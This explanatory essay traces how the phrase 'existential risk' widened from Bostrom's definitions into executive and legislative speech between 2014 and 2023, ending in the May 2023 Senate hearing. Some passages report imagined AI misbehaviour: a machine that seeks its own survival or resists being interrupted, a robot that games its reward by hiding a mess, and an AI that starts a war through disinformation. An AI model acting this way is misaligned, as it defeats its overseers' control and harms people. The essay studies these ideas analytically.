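# How the phrase "existential risk" widened in executive and policy speech, 2014 to 2024

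## What did "existential risk" mean before it entered politics?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or survive but remain permanently far below its potential. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the term in this sense in 2002. For the next decade it appeared mostly in a small academic literature on nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroids and machines more intelligent than people. From about 2014, company executives, ministers and legislators began using it for artificial intelligence (AI), and some also applied it to bioweapons, cyberattacks and other events that could kill many people without ending the species. Whether the meaning widened depends on how wide it was at the start, which scholars had not entirely settled.

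Philosophers discussed the end of humanity before the term "existential risk" existed. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) recounts that during the Cold War they did so under the heading of "nuclear ethics", because the nuclear danger overshadowed all others. The discussion faded when the Cold War ended. Bostrom's later definition of existential risk did not depend on any particular weapon.

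### Scope and intensity

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, measured a danger by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each of them would suffer) and its probability. Scope and intensity together give a grid of six cells, which Bostrom filled with these examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
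| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Besides death, "terminal" covers permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison for one person, and permanent enslavement for a people. The victim either ceases to exist or suffers irreversible harm that radically limits the life it could have had. The same idea, applied to humankind as a whole, defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

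The endurable column holds events from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years. Bostrom called such events "extremely horrible" and noted that they could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would also count as endurable, but an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been terminal for humanity. On this scale, Bostrom wrote, the world wars and the great epidemics of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

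"Existential" describes how bad an outcome would be, so a very unlikely risk can still be existential. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but it was still an existential risk because nobody could rule it out at the time.

The 2002 paper divides existential disasters into four groups with names that echo T. S. Eliot. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch" humanity survives but can never develop much further. In a "shriek" a more advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow band of what was possible, and in a "whimper" it gradually loses nearly everything of value. Bostrom ranked the bangs in a rough order of likelihood. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, with someone releasing tiny self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere. A badly programmed superintelligence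 (a machine far more capable than any person) came fourth, and a virus built by "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" came fifth. Hostile acts, including biological attacks, were therefore part of the concept from its first year. A speaker who lists bioweapons as an existential risk is still using the original meaning if the attack in question could end humanity or cripple it for good.

### Global catastrophic risk

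Most disasters that frighten governments would not meet that definition. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) uses its title term for a larger class, loosely defined as any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. It sets no exact threshold but gives two markers. An event that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify, even if it spared some region of the world entirely. The definition is deliberately vague between those markers, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

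Vague definitions like this tend to become more precise when others repeat them. Baum's (2009) review of the book in *Risk Analysis* kept only the upper marker when it summarised the definition, describing a global catastrophe as an event that caused roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more.

Bostrom and Cirkovic list many past global catastrophes, including the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Existential risks are an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. People have learned to manage wars, plagues and industrial accidents partly by living through them and changing what they do. But an existential catastrophe would leave no second attempt, so any precautions have to be taken beforehand.

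### Why the line runs where it does

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 to justify a threshold that excludes both world wars. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

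In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% leaves 7.92 billion dead and 80 million alive. Killing everyone would add 80 million deaths and also prevent all the survivors' descendants from ever living. Bostrom's lower bound for the number of future lives is about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, assuming that Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years. Reducing the chance of losing those lives by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space settlements and minds that run on computers, are higher by dozens of orders of magnitude.

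The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild. If they never did, that war would also be an existential catastrophe, although Bostrom observed that anyone who expects a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. The second is that future lives matter about as much as present ones. Bostrom and Cirkovic conceded in 2008 that the extra badness of an existential catastrophe depends "very sensitively on controversial issues in value theory". If morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway, it is much less clear that the deaths of the last 1% matter more than those of the first 99%.

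### The later definitions

In the 2013 article Bostrom also reworded the definition, so that an existential risk threatened either the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" is there because the universe will not support life for ever, so extinction at the end of a long and successful history is no failure. "Desirable" makes a value judgement explicit. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its biology, so a species that gradually changed into another would not have suffered a catastrophe merely by changing.

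The four groups of 2002 gave way to four new ones:

- Human extinction, before humanity reaches "technological maturity" (roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible).
- Permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never get that far, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation, in which they do get that far, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
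- Subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong.

Even a worldwide tyranny did not count as an existential risk if it was temporary. Bostrom said that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction.

Ord gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential risk is one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That destruction can take three forms. The first is extinction. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but lose civilisation for good. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. This third form is the furthest from ordinary usage, because it doesn't require anyone to die.

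### Trajectory change

All of these definitions concern drastic losses. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that a longer view should also consider smaller ones, and used the term "trajectory change" for any lasting shift in how well the whole future goes. Extinction is an extreme trajectory change, and a constitution or religion whose influence never fully disappears is a smaller one.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the distinction a formula. Let *P* be the probability that the world avoids existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if it does. A subscript 0 marks what happens if someone wastes the time and money at their disposal, and a subscript 1 marks what happens if they act. The gain from acting is then

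(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The part before the plus sign comes from changing the odds of catastrophe, and the rest comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. The paper applies this to a case in which terrorists could soon build a bioweapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian habits would make the future 5% worse at every later date. If the future is worth 100 without the government, and there are no other dangers, forming the government gains 1 from the lower risk and loses 5 from the worse future. Yet it is favoured by "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb for impartial action, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

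Bostrom defends the concept by arguing that it works best when likely futures fall into "very good ones and very bad ones" with little between. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects that picture of the future. But the dispute is over what to prioritise, and neither side proposes to call a 5% loss existential.

### Difficulties that scholars found

How much has to go before a loss counts? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, went through the possible answers. Extinction alone is too narrow, Greaves argued, because people who study these risks worry as much about a nuclear war that reduces the survivors to subsistence for ever, or about a totalitarian regime that never falls. A better definition uses expected value, which is the average of how good the possible futures are, weighted by how likely each one is. An event *C* is then an existential catastrophe if

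E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)],

where *V* is the value of the future, *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is "a large fraction". Greaves suggested 90% for α and added that 50% would also be reasonable. The choice matters. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation and extinction would bring it to 0. A dictatorship that lowered it to 40 would be an existential catastrophe at 50% and would not be one at 90%. Ord leaves the threshold vague as well, but writes that such a catastrophe destroys most of humanity's potential and that "very little remains", which sounds closer to the stricter number.

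Under the formula, an event can meet the definition merely by revealing a loss. If a dictatorship had secretly made itself permanent, its subjects' expectations for the future would plunge when they found out, so the discovery would qualify even though it did no damage. To avoid this odd result, Greaves preferred a version in which the event has to cause the loss.

The word "permanent" is also hard to apply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. Its arrival seems to be an existential catastrophe, since it is the sort of thing the concept exists to warn against. But if people do escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as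 any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe even if humanity is later lucky enough to escape. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that "permanent", taken strictly, excludes a collapse that lasts a billion years and then ends.

Torres also doubted that "potential" has an agreed meaning. A transhumanist, who hopes that technology will take people beyond their present biology, measures it by growth, knowledge and productive power. An anarcho-primitivist might hold that humanity fulfils its potential by going back to hunting and gathering, and no fact settles which of them is right.

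Bostrom and Ord both count slow decline as an existential catastrophe, although the word "catastrophe" suggests something quick. Bostrom defined the category he called "whimpers" as gradual. Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects arrive centuries later. He compares a civilisation that permanently gives up further progress to a child whose parents decide against schooling, a decision that causes no suffering on the day it is made. A survey of the definitions for the research group Convergence Analysis concluded that humanity could lose its potential without noticing.

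Torres found that specialists were using two definitions by January 2015. One was Bostrom's. The other was simpler and appeared on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which said that an existential risk "threatens the existence of our entire species". Torres judged it the more common usage in the literature, and it resembles the definition that the US Congress later wrote into law. Anyone can check whether an event fits this definition, but it excludes a permanent dystopia.

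Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that "existential risk" is jargon, whereas everyone understands "extinction risk", so a speaker who means extinction should say so. They kept the broader term for cases that "extinction risk" does not cover. In one such case, a totalitarian regime rules for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a volcanic eruption ruins agriculture and the last people starve. A definition limited to extinction would treat the eruption as the catastrophe, even though most of what mattered had been lost long before. Greaves had some sympathy with the complaint that many such cases are not obviously about existence, but kept the term for continuity.

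The survey for Convergence Analysis, which followed Ord's book, repeated the advice and complained that writers close to the field were applying "existential risk" to events well below the definition's threshold and treating it as interchangeable with "global catastrophic risk". The survey warned of "concept creep", the spread of a term to milder or different cases. Some of the loose usage therefore began among specialists, and it would be a mistake to hold politicians to a standard that specialists did not always meet.

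### Cause and severity

None of these definitions mentions a cause, whereas debates about AI usually sort dangers by cause. Three terms recur in those debates. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose using an AI system. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Misalignment is usually assumed to be its cause, and experts disagree about which outcomes count as loss of control. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by an international panel, also sorts risks by cause. Its categories are malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

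Cause and severity are independent. Each cell in the grid below contains an imagined case. The two cases on the right adapt Bostrom's 2002 examples, with an AI system added to the one about a virus.

| Cause | Humanity recovers | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal gang uses an AI system to break into hospital computers, and dozens of patients die | A terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone |
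| Misalignment | An AI agent with orders to free up disk space deletes a company's customer records | A superintelligent system with orders to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a computer and kills everyone |

The hospital attack is a mass-casualty event, which kills or injures many people without threatening the species. A wide range of events falls between it and the right-hand column, up to an engineered pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people. That would be a global catastrophe, but humanity could still recover.

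The right-hand column also includes outcomes in which humanity survives. A government that used AI surveillance to hold power forever would belong in the upper cell even if it killed hardly anyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example for the lower cell, in which a misaligned superintelligence takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas.

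The rows in the table are less distinct than they look. Bostrom noted in 2002 that the line between accident and intention blurs when states build dangerous technology for military ends and risk setting it off by mistake. Similarly, a person might deliberately release an AI system that nobody can then stop, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

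## How did executives and governments use the phrase from 2014 to 2022?

Between 2014 and 2022, a few well-known executives and scientists warned that AI could destroy humanity. Officials in Washington and London mostly set the warning aside as remote. Meanwhile, politicians used the word "existential" in arguments about Russia, terrorism and the climate, often more loosely than Bostrom had.

### Musk, Hawking and Altman, 2014 and 2015

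Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was among the first executives to call AI an existential threat in front of a large audience. Asked about AI at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium in October 2014, he guessed that it was "probably" "our biggest existential threat", according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. He wanted some regulation, perhaps at the international level, so that nobody would "do something very foolish". He compared AI research to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water wrongly believes he is sure to control a demon.

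The danger in that story is loss of control, since the man's only fault is overconfidence. Musk was much less clear about who was in danger and how badly. He did not mention extinction, and "our" could have meant the species, civilisation or the United States. Reporters assumed he meant the species. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), which dates the remark to 24 October, put "humanity's" in its headline, and Entis (2014), in an article of the same title for Entrepreneur, wrote "mankind's". This was a reasonable guess. Entis recalled that Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in an August tweet. The same tweet recommended *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's new book about machines that escape human control. Musk probably meant something like Bostrom's sense, but a listener at MIT could not have known that from his answer alone.

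On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". Hawking had motor neurone disease, and he had been asked about new software for the computer he spoke through. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported his view that a machine able to match or surpass people would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster. He said humans, who evolve slowly, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

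Hawking was talking about extinction caused by a machine without any help from a malicious person. In the same interview he discussed terrorists' use of the internet, quoting a warning from the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, but he treated that as a separate subject. The word "existential" appears in the BBC's article only in a quotation from Musk. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, was more hopeful in the article. He said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, destroy them, or ignore them and leave them "sidelined". By Bostrom's definition, permanently sidelining humanity might also be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone stayed alive.

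Sam Altman made the most exact statement of these years in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published early in 2015. He was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and OpenAI, where he later became chief executive, did not yet exist. The post opens by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By comparison, he thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was "more certain to happen" but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe" as a machine could.

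Like Bostrom, Altman distinguished likelihood from severity, and he ranked AI first on severity. He was less willing than Bostrom to count disease as an existential risk, because he expected some people to survive an engineered virus, which Bostrom had thought might cause extinction.

Altman also wrote in the post that a machine that killed everyone would more likely be indifferent to people than evil. It might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people currently use. He compared this to people washing their hands without wishing the bacteria any harm. Programs try to maximise a "fitness function", a measure of success set by the programmer, and Altman had learned as a student at Stanford that they often do so in ways the programmer did not predict. Survival would help with many different goals, so a machine might try to survive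 even if nobody asked it to. These problems are now called misalignment. Altman recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

Altman also spoke more loosely. In June 2015 he told an interviewer that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015). Taken literally, the remark goes further than the blog post's ranking of AI above other threats, because the greatest threat to humanity might still be unlikely. It sounds like a joke, but in the same interview Altman said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

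### Musk and Zuckerberg, 2017

Musk took the warning to politicians on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. In e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked for regulation before anything went wrong.

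This time Musk distinguished the risk from car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which he said had harmed "certain sets of people within society" but not society as a whole. This distinction concerns what Bostrom called scope and omits his other condition, that the harm be terminal. Influenza pandemics and world wars have harmed society as a whole, but humanity has recovered from them. Any global catastrophic risk could therefore count as existential by Musk's criterion.

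Musk's examples were mixed too. He said people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He also predicted that robots would do everything better than humans, admitted he was not sure what to do about it, and called this "really the scariest problem to me". In *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, Morris (2017) reported another example from the same session, in which an AI system starts a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and fake press releases, possibly to raise the value of investments in the defence industry.

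This last case is an example of misalignment, because the system does harm by pursuing a financial goal in a way that its owner presumably never intended. If a greedy investor used the same system to start the same war on purpose, that would be misuse. Musk did not say how large the war would be. Bostrom had classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, so Musk's example counts as existential only if the war becomes much worse than that.

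Reporters repeated the phrase without taking care over its exact wording. WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, has "existential risk" in the headline and "existential threat" in the first sentence. "Existential risk" is the scholars' term, and "existential threat" was already common in talk about national security, but most readers would have taken them to mean the same thing.

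Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, answered eight days later, on 23 July (The Next Web, 2017), when a viewer of his live broadcast asked about Musk's fear of AI. Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible". *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'*, a fuller account in International Business Times UK, shows how he changed the subject. Zuckerberg said that technology can always be used for good or bad, so people should be careful about what they build and how others will use it. He added that anyone who argued for slowing AI down was arguing against better diagnosis of disease and safer cars.

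Musk had mentioned car accidents as a harm too limited to compare with AI, while Zuckerberg mentioned them as one of the leading causes of death, which AI might soon help prevent. Zuckerberg did not say why a machine would stay under control. Two days later Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited", as Fortune (2017) reported. Neither man had said what would count as an existential risk, so the public could not tell whether they disagreed about the probability of extinction or about something milder.

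### Threats to states and to the climate

In security debates, politicians used "existential threat" in their own sense, to mean a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker named, usually a state. Israeli leaders had long used the term for a nuclear-armed Iran. In July 2015 General Joseph Dunford, Obama's nominee for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Russia was the country that could pose an existential threat to the United States. That year American politicians also argued about whether Islamic State, the armed group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, was an existential threat. Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, said that the dangers of the time were not existential in the way that the Second World War and the Cold War had been, but some of the administration's critics disagreed.

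Both sides of that argument judged threats by whether the United States would survive them. A state can end while most of its people live on, so nobody in the debate needed to think that Islamic State could wipe out humanity. Russia is harder to classify, because an all-out nuclear war might have destroyed the United States and, on some estimates, humanity as well.

Musk's remark about AI became part of this argument almost at once. *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*, an International Business Times report on the MIT symposium, compared AI with two threats then in the news, though Musk had mentioned neither in his answer. The headline treats all three as candidates for the same label. Islamic State threatened governments and Ebola threatened many thousands of lives, but neither was likely to end humanity.

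With climate change, the thing under threat varies more. A low-lying island state may literally cease to exist if the sea rises far enough. In September 2018 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called climate change a "direct existential threat", speaking of the whole world. That was a strong claim if the phrase is taken in its scholarly sense. Ord later put the chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for misaligned AI. Guterres was calling for urgent cuts in emissions, and the case for those cuts does not depend on climate change causing extinction.

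By 2019 "existential" was popular enough for Dictionary.com to choose it as word of the year. Its reasons included climate change, gun violence and the health of democratic institutions. Readers who first saw the phrase "existential risk" in an article about AI probably already knew the adjective from one of these debates.

Hillary Clinton joined the two vocabularies in *What Happened* (2017), her memoir of the 2016 presidential campaign. She wrote that Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Hawking had warned of an "existential security threat" from AI. "Security" does not appear in the warnings by Musk, Altman and Hawking described above. The word makes AI sound like a matter for defence ministries, but the machine Altman warned of would have been as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. Clinton took the warning seriously, and recalled that her staff feared she would start talking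 about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa.

### The White House and the Senate, 2016

The Obama administration considered the danger in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. One passage describes machines that exceed people's ability to understand or control them, and warns of havoc that would leave people without control of their future at best and "extinct at worst". It mentions recent pronouncements by "some influential industry leaders" but does not use the word "existential". The passage still covers much of what Bostrom meant by "existential risk", since a permanent loss of control could ruin humanity's future even if nobody died.

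The council nevertheless concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". One reason was that machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, according to the letter at the front of the report. The council also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on "the less extreme risks already seen today", such as failures of security, privacy and safety, and to fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

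If that argument is right, a government with limited money does not have to choose between present harms and extinction. Some of the public comments the White House had collected support the argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reprints a selection of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Alex Kozak of X, a research company that grew out of Google, wrote that developers of ordinary products should already be worrying about "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing the job. A cleaning robot might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. Bostrom's institute at Oxford also named reward hacking as one of four topics that deserved research because of long-term dangers, so the same research would address both present harms and long-term dangers.

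The overlap was smaller for another of the institute's topics, how to stop a machine from resisting human attempts to interrupt it, because a cleaning robot has little need for that research. The council's conclusion also depended on its forecast, because a government that expects general AI only after several decades can start on the special problems later.

Other commenters rejected the fear. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, a society of AI researchers, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on a mistaken belief that machines could become conscious. Day added that it was necessary to examine how people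 could "wield AI harmfully", by error or from malice. In a Wired interview that MIRI summarised, Obama said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security, but he saw "some prudence" in agreeing on benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired Congress's first hearing devoted to AI, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 November 2016. His opening statement, printed in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, does not contain the word "existential". Cruz warned that "ceding leadership" to China, Russia and other governments could harm national security, which is a threat to one country's position that comes from having too little AI.

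Senators asked about long-term risks and cited Musk's remark about a demon, according to The Register (2016), but the witnesses were calm. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought there was a lot of hype around general AI. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, compared existing systems to "idiot savants" that could search only the space people had prescribed for them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to work on questions people could already tackle. Inverse reported that Senator Bill Nelson of Florida also quoted Musk, but for a different prediction, that robots would take so many jobs that people would have to depend on the government for a living. Job losses on that scale would be a grave social problem, but far less severe than what Altman had described.

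### Committees and commissions, 2018 to 2021

In April 2018 the AI committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, reached a similar conclusion to the White House. Its members wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) quoted the passage critically and asked sarcastically what sort of "fantasist" would fear superintelligence, before naming Hawking. The White House had argued that the right policies would be the same whether or not the fear was justified. The committee dismissed the fear as out of proportion to reality without making that argument, so its conclusion depended more on the danger being remote.

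The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its final report in March 2021. Its 15 members, who included executives and security officials, said America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They saw a threat to the country's "technological predominance", a phrase quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, and named China as the rival that might take it away. The 756-page report expanded on the worry Cruz had raised earlier. Seeing the danger this way gives a government a reason to build AI faster, whereas Musk had asked regulators to make companies slow down.

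The word "existential" also entered official lists of risks after the Covid-19 pandemic showed how badly governments prepare for rare disasters. In *Our Common Agenda*, a plan for the United Nations published in September 2021, Guterres called for an effort to define and identify the "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" facing humanity. He added that the world could not wait for agreed definitions before acting. The three adjectives suggest three degrees of severity, but Guterres did not say where one ended and the next began. The plan mainly proposed watching for global dangers and preparing for them, which may not have required exact boundaries.

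Later that year a House of Lords committee on risk planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Parliament had asked it to consider "disruptive national hazards", which might include a flood or a power failure. One of the committee's members was the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and at a session on technology it heard from Simon Beard, who worked at the centre. The report's title refers to "extreme" risks, but a press briefing with the same title from the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists, described the subject as "severe and existential risks including pandemics, biological threats, climate change and space weather". A solar storm that damages power grids would be severe, but reporters who relied on the briefing could not tell which of the listed dangers were supposed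 to be existential, or whether all of them were.

People were already using mixed lists like these before the public alarm about AI in 2023, and some of the lists had little to do with AI. The US Congress was more careful and defined existential and global catastrophic risks separately in a December 2022 law.

### How narrow was the usage?

The common view that in these years "existential risk" from AI meant human extinction caused by a machine with the wrong goals is largely accurate about the cause. Musk, Hawking and Altman all feared what the machine itself would do. Those who raised harmful uses by humans, such as Zuckerberg and Day, doubted that warning and offered misuse as a more sensible worry. None of them called a terrorist with an AI system an existential risk.

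These statements match the scholarly idea less well on severity. Hawking and Altman clearly described extinction but did not use the word "existential". Musk used it in 2014 without explaining it, and in 2017 he applied it to civilisation and gave a war as his example. A search for the phrase in this period therefore finds mostly Musk and misses the two statements that best match the scholarly idea. The evidence is also thin, because one man who likes vivid comparisons cannot represent executives in general.

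Scholars had included more causes of existential risk than the executives did, since Bostrom had counted deliberate attacks from the start. A later speaker who called an AI-designed plague an existential risk would therefore depart from Musk's and Altman's usage, but not necessarily from Bostrom's.

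## What did witnesses and legislators mean by it in the hearings of 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months the US Senate was asking AI executives how to regulate their products. Some of the witnesses had already warned in public that AI might end humanity, but they said much less about that to legislators, who rarely pressed them on it. Senators mostly wanted to talk about jobs, elections, privacy and, by July, biological weapons.

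### Altman and Blumenthal, 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the first hearing, held by the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He opened it by playing a computer-made copy of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then listed harms that AI was already causing, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud. Before asking anyone else about their worst fear, he said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would cost millions of workers their jobs.

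The witnesses were Sam Altman, by then the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a longtime critic of the methods behind systems like ChatGPT. In his first round of questions, Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 blog post, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared Blumenthal's concern about employment.

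The 2015 sentence was about human survival, not employment. Altman's post had described a machine that might kill everyone while pursuing some unrelated goal. Blumenthal may have known this. He made his suggestion tentatively, and later in the hearing he mentioned that he and Altman had spoken in private. Perhaps he only wanted to turn the conversation to his own subject. But anyone in the room who had not read the post heard him explain a warning about human survival as a warning about jobs.

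Altman did not correct him. He answered the question about jobs but not the one about his nightmare. He expected a significant effect on employment, thought it very hard to predict what form that would take, and believed that later jobs would be better. He said people should think of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. This took the discussion further from the blog post, because a reassuring description of GPT-4 has little bearing on the post's subject, a machine that did not exist yet and that might act for itself.

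After Montgomery spoke about retraining workers, Marcus returned to the original question. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) might be 50 years away and would replace a large fraction of human jobs. He added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal asked Altman if he wanted to respond.

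Altman said his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry" would "cause significant harm to the world". "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", he said. He said the harm could happen in many ways, and that this fear was part of why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI.

Altman's reply restored some of the gravity of the 2015 sentence but almost none of its content. "Significant harm to the world" would include human extinction, but also a bad pandemic or a financial crisis. The cause is just as unclear, since Altman's "we" could mean a careless company, a machine with the wrong goals, or an industry whose products criminals abuse. Blumenthal thanked him without asking which he meant. The next questioner, Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether language models could manipulate voters.

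Altman's written evidence dealt with the products OpenAI was already selling. The safety sections of *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) discussed privacy, children, factual accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and outside experts had looked for false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information about "conventional and unconventional weapons". The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had also made a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4's "ability to carry out certain autonomous actions". This item recalls the blog post, because such an evaluation is a way of looking for early signs that a system could escape human control.

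Altman had not necessarily changed his mind since 2015. The subcommittee had called him to talk about regulation, and a company that asks for rules on its products has good reason to describe those products. Still, a senator who relied on the written safety sections and the exchange with Blumenthal would have learned nothing about why Altman once ranked AI above an engineered plague as a threat.

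### The rest of the May hearing

Nobody at the hearing used the phrase "existential risk". Among the senators, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, came closest to the idea. He asked the witnesses to assume that AI had a "berserk wing" of developers or users who might, on purpose or by accident, use it "to kill all of us". He then asked each witness for two or three specific rules.

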